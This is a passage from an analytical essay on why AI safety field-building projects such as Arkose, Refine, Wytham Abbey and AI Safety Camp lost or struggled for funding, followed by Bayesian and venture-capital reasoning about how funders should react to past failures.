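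Applicants couldn't tell how high Open Philanthropy's new funding bar was, because the guidance to grantmakers defined it by comparison with particular grants, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish the tiers. A commenter who helped found charities at Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that this uncertainty made Charity Entrepreneurship more hesitant to start projects that would need Open Philanthropy's longtermist money.

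### A venue that passed one bar and failed the next

Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, was one project affected by the new funding bar. Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Ventures Foundation £17.3 million (about $23 million) to buy, renovate and run it as a venue for workshops and conferences. Effective Ventures bought it in April 2022, when FTX's money made resources look abundant. From the start, the two organisations planned to review its impact and sell it if other uses of the money looked better.

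Max Daniel carried out the review for Open Philanthropy. He counted three benefits: the money saved by events that would otherwise have been held elsewhere, the value of events that would not have happened without the abbey, and any improvement in the events it hosted. The running costs alone, without the money tied up in the building, clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would now pay for those benefits. The abbey would "comfortably" have passed the bar in force before November 2022. Daniel recommended a sale and called it "basically a tragic story", since the team had run the venue well.

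Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the original funding, wrote in the comments on Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* (2024) that he had underestimated staff and maintenance costs and had hoped for more excellent events. He still guessed that continuing would have looked wise by the early 2030s. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity about owning a manor house. Daniel replied that publicity was among his top ten considerations but not his top three. The sale was completed in November 2025, for less than £6 million according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

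Smaller projects had less time to adjust. AI Safety Support, which offered newcomers coaching, a newsletter and other help, ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. A donor who could have paid for a whole year held back, taking the delay as a sign that the fund doubted the project. JJ Hepworth, who ran AI Safety Support, learned only after announcing its closure that the fund hadn't decided because it was short of money itself. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) puts the fund's gap at about $450,000 a month. Hepworth was also burnt out and no longer wanted to run the project even if someone paid for it. AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in research, also had trouble raising money in these years.

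### Arkose

Gates's new organisation, Arkose, kept the personal conversations and dropped most of the Hub's other aims. It offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine-learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers. In mid-2024, Gates handed it over to Victoria Brook.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 people, 179 of whom it had found by emailing researchers with papers at leading conferences. It emailed 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded, or roughly five to twelve a week. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average. Staff described the risks from AI, connected safety research to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or reading. They could also introduce people to one of 41 advisers, and 114 people set goals for Arkose to check on later.

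Of those 311 people, 52% filled in a feedback form straight after their first call, and 78% of the respondents said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or at least 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to.

The timing of the form is a bigger weakness than the response rate. In an update halfway through, Arkose said the form asked how much people thought the call would change their involvement, so the answers were predictions. Gates's earlier interviews are a reason for caution about such predictions, because five or six months afterwards only 15% of those who replied said they had done anything new in their work. The two groups aren't directly comparable. Arkose's participants had chosen to book a call about AI safety, which makes them more likely to act, but also more likely to have acted without the call. Arkose did send a second form after six months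 and said people reported a variety of concrete steps, but it kept the details of individual successes private.

Arkose was cheap, with a total cost of about $1,000 per call according to its fundraising page on Manifund. Each person who said they had sped up their involvement therefore cost $1,300 if everyone Arkose called benefited at the same rate as those who gave feedback, or $2,500 if nobody else benefited. Arkose thought that bringing a professor's involvement forward by one to three months would be a great outcome. That would be excellent value if "involvement" meant full-time research but worth far less if it meant reading a few more papers, and the feedback form couldn't distinguish the two.

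In its last appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000 to keep going for a year and said several funders had told it that it was close to their bar "but not quite there". Over its final year, it applied to every major funder interested in AI safety field-building and to several minor ones. When Arkose announced its closure, a reader asked why funders had turned it down despite the positive surveys. Arkose replied that funders had given very little feedback, and often none, but guessed that they might worry about clumsy outreach putting senior researchers off AI safety. With little money left and so little feedback, its staff chose to close instead of redesigning the organisation around what funders might want.

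Several funders saw some value in Arkose. A project just above a funder's funding bar can get a full grant while one just below it gets nothing, so a small difference in the funder's estimate can decide whether an organisation survives. Better evidence might have helped Arkose clear the bar, or it might have shown that the calls changed very little.

### Refine, where the participants were happy and the organiser wasn't

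Participants can be highly satisfied with a programme that misses its target. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for people who might develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. All five participants in the first cohort said they would highly recommend it and that it was more useful than what they would have done otherwise. But Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) scores the programme zero out of five against its original target. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a research direction, another had moved towards field-building, and the last wanted to learn more first.

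Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, faulted its recruitment and teaching. Refine had advertised mostly on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, which drew similar people, and Shimi thought it should have taught the state of the art earlier. Shimi also came to doubt the aim of training other people to find new approaches, because it put off the question of what those approaches should be. Shimi wanted to work on that question directly, and thought MATS and others were doing field-building better.

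Of all these projects, Refine has the clearest evidence of missing its goal, and it did not end for lack of money. Shimi still expected most of the five to contribute to the field. The Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley, also closed because the people running it had changed their minds about its value.

### Payments to undergraduate organisers

Open Philanthropy's University Group Organizer Fellowship had paid students to run effective altruism and AI safety groups, typically at $21–27 an hour for undergraduates in the United States. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that Open Philanthropy would accept no new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December 2024. It would still pay for AI safety groups' expenses, graduate organisers and people who organised full-time.

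Eli Rose, who worked on the team, called this a difficult decision. In surveys, organisers said on average that stipends increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours, and some couldn't have organised at all without them. But they also said other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. Undergraduates who run other student groups are rarely paid. Organisers already had to explain unusual ideas, and Rose didn't want them to have to defend their pay as well.

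Habryka objected that turning down cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money, and that students would respect a group more for sticking to its principles. A commenter, David T, answered that paid organisers might do more work without being more cost-effective. Suppose a student would organise for five hours a week unpaid, or eight hours at $24 an hour. The stipend costs $192 a week and buys three extra hours, at $64 each. Its value for money depends on what an hour of organising achieves and how many students the payments put off, and Rose estimated neither. Another commenter, Jason, proposed keeping stipends for students who needed the money, which would have still paid many of those who couldn't organise otherwise.

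Rose wrote that the decision to end the stipends didn't reflect any change in Open Philanthropy's view of student groups, which its data suggested were often very impactful. Open Philanthropy repeated the point when it later handed the funding of AI safety groups to Kairos.

### How much of the retreat came from lost money?

The collapse of FTX cost the field a lot of expected funding, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year according to *Observations on the funding landscape*, but other funders didn't cut back. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) put its annual giving at over $750 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $13 million on AI safety in its first round of 2023, compared with about $7 million in all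 of 2022, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). In 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams were limited more by staff time than by money, so some projects may have gone unfunded because nobody had time to investigate them.

The loss of FTX's money explains the end of the Hub and much of what happened to Wytham Abbey and AI Safety Support, but it is a poor explanation for Arkose's closure in 2025. Coefficient's field-building team gave away over $150 million that year, and Arkose needed $200,000, little more than a thousandth of that. Funders could afford Arkose but chose to spend the money elsewhere.

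| Case | Effect measured | Reason for ending | What a funder could fairly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Field Building Hub | 51% of 82 interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but the interviews came before the Hub; weak results from the survey pilot | Its funder collapsed | Interviews deserved another try; the survey needed a new design |
| Refine | None of five participants met the target; all five would recommend it | Its organiser preferred to do research | This design missed its goal, in a very small sample |
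| AI Safety Support | No figures in its closing statement | Money ran out during a long wait; burnout | Nothing about the quality of its work |
| Wytham Abbey | Benefits worth less than its running costs under the new bar | Higher funding bar, and higher costs than expected | Worth funding only when money is plentiful |
| Undergraduate stipends | More hours and motivation; some bad feeling on campus | Concern about how the payments looked | Student groups remained worth funding |
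| Arkose | 78% of the 52% who gave feedback expected to get involved faster | Every major funder declined | Several funders put it just below their bar; its real effect is unknown |

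## Why did AI Safety Camp struggle for money when its alumni did well?

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into small teams that each spend about three months on a project. Linda Linsefors started it in 2018. Remmelt Ellen, who co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands but no longer considers himself part of that community, has helped run nearly every edition. The first camps met in person, but since the pandemic most have been online and part-time. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen counted 43 jobs in AI safety that alumni had taken and ten organisations they had founded. Yet Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth camp, in early 2024, without salaries, and warned that there would be no tenth unless someone paid for it.

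The format had changed by then. In the early camps, participants made most of the decisions about their projects, and outside researchers mentored them. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation that the camp did not commission, reports that participants got surprisingly little from these mentors, most of whom had little time. In the 2022 camp, established researchers proposed the projects. From 2023 on, anyone could apply to lead one. A lead writes a plan, gets feedback from the organisers, picks a team and works with them on the project. Leads for the 2026 camp needed only "some research experience", according to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*.

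Open recruitment let the camp grow without competing for well-known mentors, and the leads took over the slow work of choosing participants. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) reported 130 participants and 26 projects for the ninth edition, on subjects from the theory of agents to copyright litigation. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gave a final count of 159 participants, the most of any camp, and said the edition had the smallest staff.

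The camp had raised money more easily a few years before. By July 2022, it had received $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, $180,000 from EA Funds and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*. After FTX collapsed, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case its creditors claimed the money back. They froze a year's pay for three staff, and their operations coordinator left.

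### What Arb Research measured

The organisers had no time for a follow-up study, so they paid Arb Research to do one. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They traced 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online, and surveyed alumni in general.

Twenty-one of the 101 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work from their camp project. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career. In the survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Arb expected satisfied alumni to be over-represented among the replies.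 If those four were the only ones of the 249 participants to change course, the rate would be 1.6%.

Sam Holton, who led the work, settled on 5–10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right. The cost per new researcher then depends on how much is spent on a camp of about 100 people:

| Cost of the camp | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

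In their appeal, the organisers quoted $12,000 to $30,000, the two middle figures. These pair the cheaper camp with the lower rate and the more expensive camp with the higher rate. The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and participant stipends account for most of the difference between the two budgets.

Eight people out of 101 is also too few to give a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb also had no comparison group, but neither did better-funded programmes, so this can't explain why funders treated the camp differently. In January 2024, Chris Clay, who had compiled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to work out what share of alumni would have entered the field anyway. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody has done this.

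For comparison, Holton used the Long-Term Future Fund's grants database, where the fund paid about $53,000 a year for someone to build their skills and about $80,000 a year for a working researcher. The camp looks cheap beside either figure. But Holton noted that it reaches people at an earlier stage, and that new researchers help only if the field is short of people rather than money to employ them.

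A reader asked how the camp would score in the Center for AI Safety's models, which count quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Holton assumed that each $30,000 produces ten years of research, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. He cut this to about 75 after applying the models' 20% annual discount and supposing that only half the recruits become scientists, and to about half that if recruits take three years to get started. In the same models, paying a talented scientist yields 170. So the camp can look like a good or a poor use of money depending on the discount rate.

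### What the Long-Term Future Fund judged

The Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $85,000 in 2021 but turned it down for the 2023 edition. Oliver Habryka, who considered the application, later explained why in a comment on the organisers' appeal. He mostly evaluated the leads and their teams, because the new format gave the leads so much responsibility. He was "unexcited about almost all" of them and their research directions. He thought about funding only those he liked, but there were too few, and he recommended against a grant.

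Habryka still felt "pretty good" about the fund's past grants to the camps. But he judged the new leads to be much worse than those of past years, so he wasn't willing to predict the next camp's results from those of earlier camps, which he thought Arb had done. A commenter on Arb's assessment similarly complained that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Arb's main estimate does leave out the in-person camps, but the three camps it uses all took place before the open call for leads, so it can't show whether Habryka was right about the new format.

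Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo who started out at the 2022 camp, had looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those from his own year, which established mentors had proposed. Linsefors replied that Habryka's view was one person's opinion, and that most people in AI safety are not excited by most of what others in the field do. The camp accepted any project that met a minimum standard, so she expected any evaluator to find a few good projects and many bad ones, and different evaluators to disagree about which were good. She also pointed out that Habryka changed his mind just as money ran short across the field.

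The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a project. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors argues that three months of part-time work can't produce much, and that most of the value lies in what people learn and whom they meet. On that view, a mediocre project can still train a good researcher. The finding that mentors had added little in earlier camps gives this only some support, since a mentor who drops in occasionally can't do much harm either. In the new format, newcomers spend the whole camp on the lead's idea, and a lead with poor judgement may pass that judgement on to them.

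Habryka did not know that a project from the 2023 camp, on policy for high-risk AI, would go on to receive $594,000 in grants, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. That is over 40% of the $1.4 million that Ellen lists for projects from all the camps. The Long-Term Future Fund had declined to fund the edition that produced the camp's best-funded project. Grants show what funders thought of the project, not what it achieved, and Habryka had acknowledged that a few of the teams were promising. But a programme that backs many unproven leads needs only a few successes, so an evaluator who looks at the typical project will undervalue it unless the good ones can be identified and funded in advance.

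### Kwa's objections

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had "some good reason" for declining to fund the camp. He asked whether anyone had written the case against it, then sketched one himself.

He first argued that the best applicants would go to MATS, which had improved for two years and had more prestige. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less able on average, and said this was by design. She argued that anyone who concludes that only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that selection never misses any of it. Several people had gone from the camp to MATS, which suggests that selectors miss some. Marius Hobbhahn, the co-founder of Apollo, had attended both. He thought MATS did more for participants, but that the camp was about 50 times cheaper and better suited to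 people who wanted to test their interest while keeping a job or studying for a degree.

A reader multiplied Arb's figure for the cost per new researcher by 50 and got an implausible $600,000 to $1.5 million for MATS. Linsefors explained that Hobbhahn must have meant the cost per participant. The camp spent $600 to $3,000 per participant, and she guessed that MATS spent about $50,000. By those figures, MATS spent 17 to 83 times as much per participant. It is still unknown how the two programs compare on cost per new researcher.

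Kwa also noticed that all but two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2021 or earlier, and that neither of the later ones had appeared at a top conference. Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers, going back to 2018. Six papers in four years and two in the next two are too few to show a decline. Ellen added that the camp did not aim at journals and had produced about 50 pieces of research in all, many of them forum posts. Kwa read one of these and thought it was slightly worse than a project of his own that he hadn't considered worth publishing. A member of the team replied that beginners had done the work part-time.

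The objection that caused the most offence was about Ellen himself. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe. He had been promoting an outside researcher's arguments for this view, and some of the camp's projects drew on them. Kwa was 90% sure the arguments were worthless. He later clarified that he did not mean to attack Ellen's character but doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad, which is part of an organiser's job. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen accepted projects separately and that most of them were hers. Bushnaq recalled similar posts from Ellen during the 2022 camp but had still found the camp "fantastic". Ellen apologised for sharing unpolished work but stood by the argument, and said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the researcher $170,000.

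Finally, Kwa objected that the camp had paid for its own evaluation, and that counting researchers is the wrong measure when a few of them do most of the valuable work. Arb had disclosed that two of its directors were alumni, and that they and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. One of those directors, Gavin Leech, was among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had wanted to test their own beliefs and did not expect to hire Arb again. Ellen conceded that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". On the second objection, Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had contributed to their success, for a second report, but no such report seems to have followed.

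The organisers answered Kwa better than they answered Habryka. One reader who had initially found Kwa's comment helpful later agreed with the organisers' replies on all four points. But those replies gave funders little reason to expect the new leads to do well.

### Problems with the pitch

In 2025, a former participant who had founded AI safety and effective altruism groups in Hungary tried to explain why a programme that "almost everyone loves" couldn't raise money. He thought the camp's impact was excellent and blamed how the camp presented and organised itself.

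The camp asked for one budget to cover both technical research and campaigns to stop AI development. Many donors would fund one but not the other. A government employee might also not want to lead a project at an organisation that hosts activists. Ellen had resisted separate funds because he feared that organisers would split into factions and end up on different salaries, even though they all spent at least half their time on work that served every project.

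His own reputation made matters worse, because some grantmakers would find it awkward to pay the salary of someone with his public positions. Ellen acknowledged that he had harshly criticised Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, for supporting AI companies, but that doesn't show that it turned the camp down because of this. By Ellen's account, the organisers had never applied to its regular programmes, which they thought favoured university courses and highly selective schemes. They had made only a brief, unsuccessful request in early 2023 for money to replace their FTX grant, so for the camp's first several years Open Philanthropy had no full application to judge.

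Stipends inflated the budget, making up $230,000 of the organisers' $300,000 fundraising goal for the eleventh camp. Linsefors agreed that stipends were the least cost-effective part of the programme, contributing perhaps a fifth of its value, and the organisers had planned to fund them last. But a donor glancing at the goal could easily miss that $40,000 would pay for a camp of 25 projects.

Another criticism in the analysis was that the low bar for projects let in weak ones, which put off the strongest potential leads. Chris Leong, who had taken part in one camp and led a project at another, thought newcomers needed more help judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Linsefors said the organisers already required every project to have a plausible account of how it would reduce risk. But in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, she admitted that they had not explained clearly enough how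 the camp itself would do so.

### Who paid for the later camps

The tenth camp went ahead in 2025. Donors gave $65,500 through Manifund and $7,500 privately, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $30,000 in small early grants but no main grant. Bushnaq gave €5,000 of his own money. Applications rose by 65%, to 405.

Raising money for the eleventh camp was harder at first. Austin Chen gave $1,000 but didn't give more because he was mostly relying on what others had written, didn't understand why other donors weren't more enthusiastic, disliked the campaigning projects, and noted that Linsefors was leaving. Linsefors explained that she was leaving because she was tired of organising and had no complaint about the camp. The appeal eventually raised $45,115.

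The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp in its 2025 round, $110,000 of it to match other people's donations. The fund ran three separate panels that year, and the whole sum came from the three recommenders on its "Freedom Track". The six on the main track recommended nothing for the camp. MATS was recommended $289,000 by the main track and nothing by the Freedom Track. Two of the three Freedom Track recommenders had publicly supported the camp. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, had called it the first programme of its kind he would back, and Nell Watson had developed projects at several editions. The fund published figures only by track, so it isn't clear whether either of them supported the grant.

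The organisers also made changes in response to some of the criticisms. AI Safety Camp began letting donors of $5,000 or more choose which kind of project to support. Campaigns to stop or pause AI had put off some donors, but others gave $15,000 of the first $20,000 for them. Robert Kralisch, who had taken over the research projects, accepted 19 of 31 proposals (about 61%), compared with about 80% two years earlier.

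The eleventh camp ran from January to April 2026. *AI Safety Camp 11* lists projects ranging from recruiting organisers for Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, to testing classifiers that monitor AI models for dangerous behaviour. For the twelfth camp, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs. In late January, Ellen's Manifund appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had raised nothing towards its $20,000 minimum. But the matching offer ran until the end of March, and a later appeal implied that donors had claimed about $60,000 of it by then.

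By this time the camp had little in common with the ones Arb had studied. Anyone could propose a project, campaigns had grown from about one project in six to one in three, and Ellen was the only organiser left from the earlier editions. The alumni's success could persuade donors only if they believed the next camp would produce similar alumni despite these changes. A donor who thought the changes mattered a great deal could admire the alumni and still decline to fund the camp, as Habryka had. The organisers never had a study of the camps since 2023 to show that the next one would resemble the earlier ones.

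## Why does a past failure make funders less willing to pay for the next attempt?

When a programme disappoints, a funder has some reason to expect less of the next one like it. That reason is weaker if good programmes often disappoint too.

Suppose a funder thinks a certain type of programme has a 50% chance of working. Within two years, a programme that works shows clear results 40% of the time, and a useless one seems to show them 10% of the time. The funder pays for one and sees no clear results. Since 60% of working programmes and 90% of useless ones disappoint in this way, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives a new estimate of

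(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

Three independent disappointing results would lower a funder's estimate of the chance that the programme works to about 23%. If working programmes showed clear results 80% of the time, a single disappointing result would lower it to about 18%. A funder with weak measurements should therefore react less to a bad result than a funder with good measurements.

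Real measurements in field-building can be weaker still. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that BlueDot's 2022 course raised the share of participants working on AI safety from 30% to 36%, as BlueDot estimated, and that it had no effect. A study comparing 100 participants with 100 similar people would detect an effect of that size only about 15% of the time. If the study detected no effect, the funder's estimate of the chance that the course worked should fall from 50% to about 47%. If a study with 1,000 people in each group detected no effect, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

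The three disappointments also have to be independent. If three editions of a course all rely on the same poor follow-up survey, whatever hid the effect the first time probably hid it again, and the funder has learned little more than it would have from one edition. Some closures, like that of the AI Safety Field Building Hub after FTX collapsed, aren't evidence about whether field-building works.

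If a funder needs at least a 45% chance of success, the fall from 50% to 40% turns a yes into a no. Nobody then runs the second attempt, which might have shown that the first result was misleading. (A clear success would have raised the estimate to 80%.)

### Idea, team, timing or measure

The calculation treats the programme as a single thing, but a bad result may come from the idea, the team or the timing, or the measure may have missed a real effect. A new team should reassure funders only to the extent that the old team caused the bad result.

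For example, suppose a programme works only if its idea is sound and its team is capable, and the funder gives each condition a 70% chance, independent of the other. The measurements are the same as before.

| Chance that the next attempt works | Same team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 49% | 49% |
| After a disappointment, if working programmes show results 40% of the time | 39% | 45% |
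| After a disappointment, if working programmes show results 80% of the time | 18% | 36% |

The new team has better odds because the old one may have been at fault, but its odds stay below 49% because the funder now doubts the idea as well. If the funder knew that the old team had never managed to run the programme properly, the failure wouldn't count against the new team. Changing the team would make no difference if the funder knew that the idea was bad. The same reasoning applies to success. Habryka, for example, refused to credit AI Safety Camp's new project leads with the results of earlier ones.

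People can disagree about what failed even after an independent evaluation. In 2006, the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, launched its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative. It paid groups such as GuideStar, Charity Navigator and GiveWell to publish information about charities, hoping donors would use it. The foundation's *Evaluation of the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (2011), a call for evaluators, defined success as informing 10% of individual giving in the United States, or about $20 billion a year. The initiative cost $12 million over eight years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving* (2014).

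The evaluation found that the grants had hardly changed how people gave. Paul Brest, Hewlett's former president, said that any impact "was not a discernable or measurable impact in achieving the goal". In 2014, the Hewlett Foundation announced that it would wind down the strategy "rather than try to 'fix'" it.

William Schambra, a critic at the Hudson Institute, blamed the idea itself, saying any fundraiser could have told Hewlett that ordinary donors wouldn't give based on how charities compared. A 2010 survey supports him, finding that 85% of donors called a charity's performance very important but only 2% gave on the basis of such comparisons. GiveWell (2014) faulted the measure of success instead, calling the 10% goal "unrealistic and unnecessary", at least in the time allowed.

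GiveWell had an interest in the answer, but the arithmetic supports its position. If the initiative had influenced just 0.1% of individual giving, it would have missed its 10% target by a factor of 100 while still influencing about $200 million a year, many times the initiative's total cost. An evaluation against that target can't distinguish this outcome from no effect. Evaluating the initiative as a whole also doesn't settle the value of each grantee. GiveWell received $500,000 from it over five years, and Coefficient Giving later grew out of GiveWell.

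Bad timing is the easiest explanation to abuse. Nonprofit Quarterly complains that foundations' confessions of failure often amount to saying that a grant came too early or that a community wasn't ready for help. It notes that Hewlett explained the failure of an earlier community programme this way. A funder can test this excuse by asking whether other projects started at the same time did better.

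### Which past projects count?

A funder who wants to know how often similar projects succeed must first decide which projects are similar. A proposal for one-to-one calls with machine-learning researchers could be compared with just Arkose and Gates's earlier interviews, or with all AI safety field-building, including MATS and BlueDot. Applicants will tend to favour the broader comparison, while sceptics will tend to favour the narrower one.

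A funder can use both. Let *m* be the success rate in the broad class, and suppose that *s* of the *n* projects in the narrow class succeeded. A standard way to combine them is

estimate = (*k* × *m* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*),

where *k* is the number of narrow cases that the broad rate is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of all programmes succeed and that neither of two earlier call services did. The narrow class alone gives an estimate of zero, which is absurd after two cases. With *k* = 10 the estimate is 25%, and with *k* = 2 it is 15%.

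The right value of *k* depends on how much success rates differ between types of programme. Two failures should hardly matter if calls, courses and fellowships succeed at similar rates, because the broad rate then deserves a lot of weight, but they matter a great deal if some types nearly always work and others nearly never do. AI safety has had too few programmes and comparison groups for anyone to estimate this variation well, so competent funders can reach quite different answers from the same history.

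Knowing why a program failed helps funders decide which other programs to compare it with. Refine's organiser thought it had missed its target partly because it advertised on websites that drew similar people. If so, its failure is evidence against any incubator that recruits in the same places, whatever subject it teaches, and weaker evidence against one that recruits elsewhere.

### Founders who fail and try again

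Venture capital has better data on second attempts than philanthropy does. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 venture-backed companies, nearly all from 1986 to 2000. The study counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Its models adjust for factors including industry, year, location and the company's stage of development.

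| Founder's record | Predicted success rate | With a more experienced investor | With a less experienced investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| Failed before | 21.8% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| First venture | 20.9% | 20.9% | 14.3% |

The last two columns don't match the first exactly because they come from a model that counts companies instead of founders. In both models, founders who had failed did at least as well as beginners. Most start-ups in the sample didn't go public, so one failure was weak evidence against a founder, while a success was much stronger evidence in favour. These results gave investors who would back a beginner no reason to refuse someone merely for having failed.

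But the study only covers founders who raised money again. Its summary figures imply that about 12% of founders who succeeded the first time started a second venture-backed company, compared with about 7% of those who failed. Some of the others won't have tried, but investors probably turned many of them down. The 21.8% is therefore the success rate of failed founders whom investors chose to back again, and the rate for all failed founders could well be lower.

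The investor's experience made a large difference for first-time founders and for those who had failed, but almost none for those who had already succeeded. Experienced investors may pick better when a founder's record is unclear, or they may give more help. Knowing the founder also seems to matter, perhaps because an investor who watched the first company fail has some idea why it did. Among founders who had failed, those whose second company shared an investor with their first were about nine percentage points more likely to succeed than those with only new investors.

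Gompers and colleagues also looked at timing. Of the computer start-ups founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. A founder who failed in the 1985 group was one of many, but timing wasn't pure luck, because founders who had started in a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again. By analogy, a field-builder who depended on one new donor in 2022 can fairly blame FTX for the project's closure, but a funder might still ask why it had no other source of money.

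Studies of the much larger group of founders without venture capital are less consistent. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) cites one study in which founders succeeded after failing, and another in which they failed after a success and then succeeded again.

None of these rates applies directly to philanthropy. A stock-market listing is public and hard to fake, whereas a field-building programme can look successful when its alumni would have done well without it. Investors can also afford many failures because one success may return many times what they put in. A large funder of field-building is in a similar position if a few projects produce most of the value, but it can't tell as clearly which projects those were.

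### How backers react to a failure

*How Do Investors Evaluate Past Entrepreneurial Failure?* (Zunino, Dushnitsky and Van Praag, 2022) used three online experiments to test whether investors react sensibly to failure. People with investment experience saw a pitch based on a real company that was raising £350,000 on a crowdfunding site. Some read that the founder had sold a previous company for 11 times the money invested in it, while others read that the previous company had gone out of business.

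In the first experiment, with 269 people, those who read that the founder had sold a previous company would have invested £757 on average. Those who read that the company had failed would have invested £297, or 61% less. A third group, who read about a founder with no previous company, would have invested £556. The experimenters then showed some people evidence of the founder's skill: a place on *Forbes* magazine's "30 Under 30" list, earned at the earlier company. These people would have invested £925 on average in the founder who had failed and £555 in the one who had succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 140 people, found a similar drop in investment after failure and a similar recovery when people saw evidence of skill.

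The third experiment, with 130 people, replaced the evidence of skill with evidence of bad luck, an outbreak of *E. coli* infections that had hit the founder's previous business. This didn't restore investment. Zunino and colleagues argue that the investors were right, because an outbreak can ruin skilled and unskilled founders alike. The estimate is too imprecise to prove that bad luck makes no difference, but the argument is sound. If it holds for grantmakers, a field-builder who lost FTX funding needs to do more than point to the bankruptcy, which removes one reason to doubt the team but doesn't show that the team was good.

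These results call for caution because nobody had to invest real money, and the first experiment kept fewer than half of the 627 people it recruited. Crowdfunding investors also see only a page or two of information, while a grantmaker can interview the founder, call former colleagues and ask for the data. A large funder should be better at telling lack of skill from bad luck, if someone there has time to do it. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, a field experiment, found that real early-stage investors responded strongly to information about the founding team but not to information about how the company was doing, which suggests that they care most about the people.

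Small donors may also use bad news about a charity as an excuse not to give. *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give* reports experiments in which people used a charity's imperfect performance to justify keeping their money. In one, 400 online workers made five choices about how much to keep and how much to give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. In related work described on VoxEU, people also used risk to their own payoff as an excuse, which suggests concern about the charity wasn't the whole explanation.

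This applies poorly to institutional funders, whose staff can't keep the money they don't give away. It may apply better to individual donors on a platform like Manifund, who can close the page and keep their money.

Foundations act on disappointing evaluations. In *Understanding & Sharing What Works*, Buteau and Glickman (2018) surveyed 119 chief executives of American foundations that gave at least $5 million a year, and interviewed 41. Of those interviewed, 80% said their foundation used what it learned to make decisions, such as whether to continue, change or end a programme. But the survey didn't cover how often foundations made each of these decisions, or whether the evidence justified them.

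The George Gund Foundation in Cleveland surveyed its grantees in 2003, and they criticised the unclear goals and confusing guidelines of its civic affairs programme. The foundation closed the $1 million programme and spent the money elsewhere, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Charities a Voice* (2005). Unclear goals and guidelines are management faults that a foundation can fix, so closing the programme makes sense only if the foundation also doubted the idea or had something better to fund.

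### Blame, reputation and time

A grantmaker may avoid a second attempt even when its expected gain is positive, because of how another failure would look. Suppose a grant costs 1 unit and has a 40% chance of producing 3 units of value, for an expected gain of 0.2. Suppose also that if it fails, colleagues will say the grantmaker should have known better, and the grantmaker would give up 0.5 units to avoid that criticism. The 60% chance of failure then lowers the expected gain by 0.3, turning it into a loss of 0.1. The grantmaker would still fund a new idea with the same odds and payoff, because nobody could point to an earlier failure as a warning.

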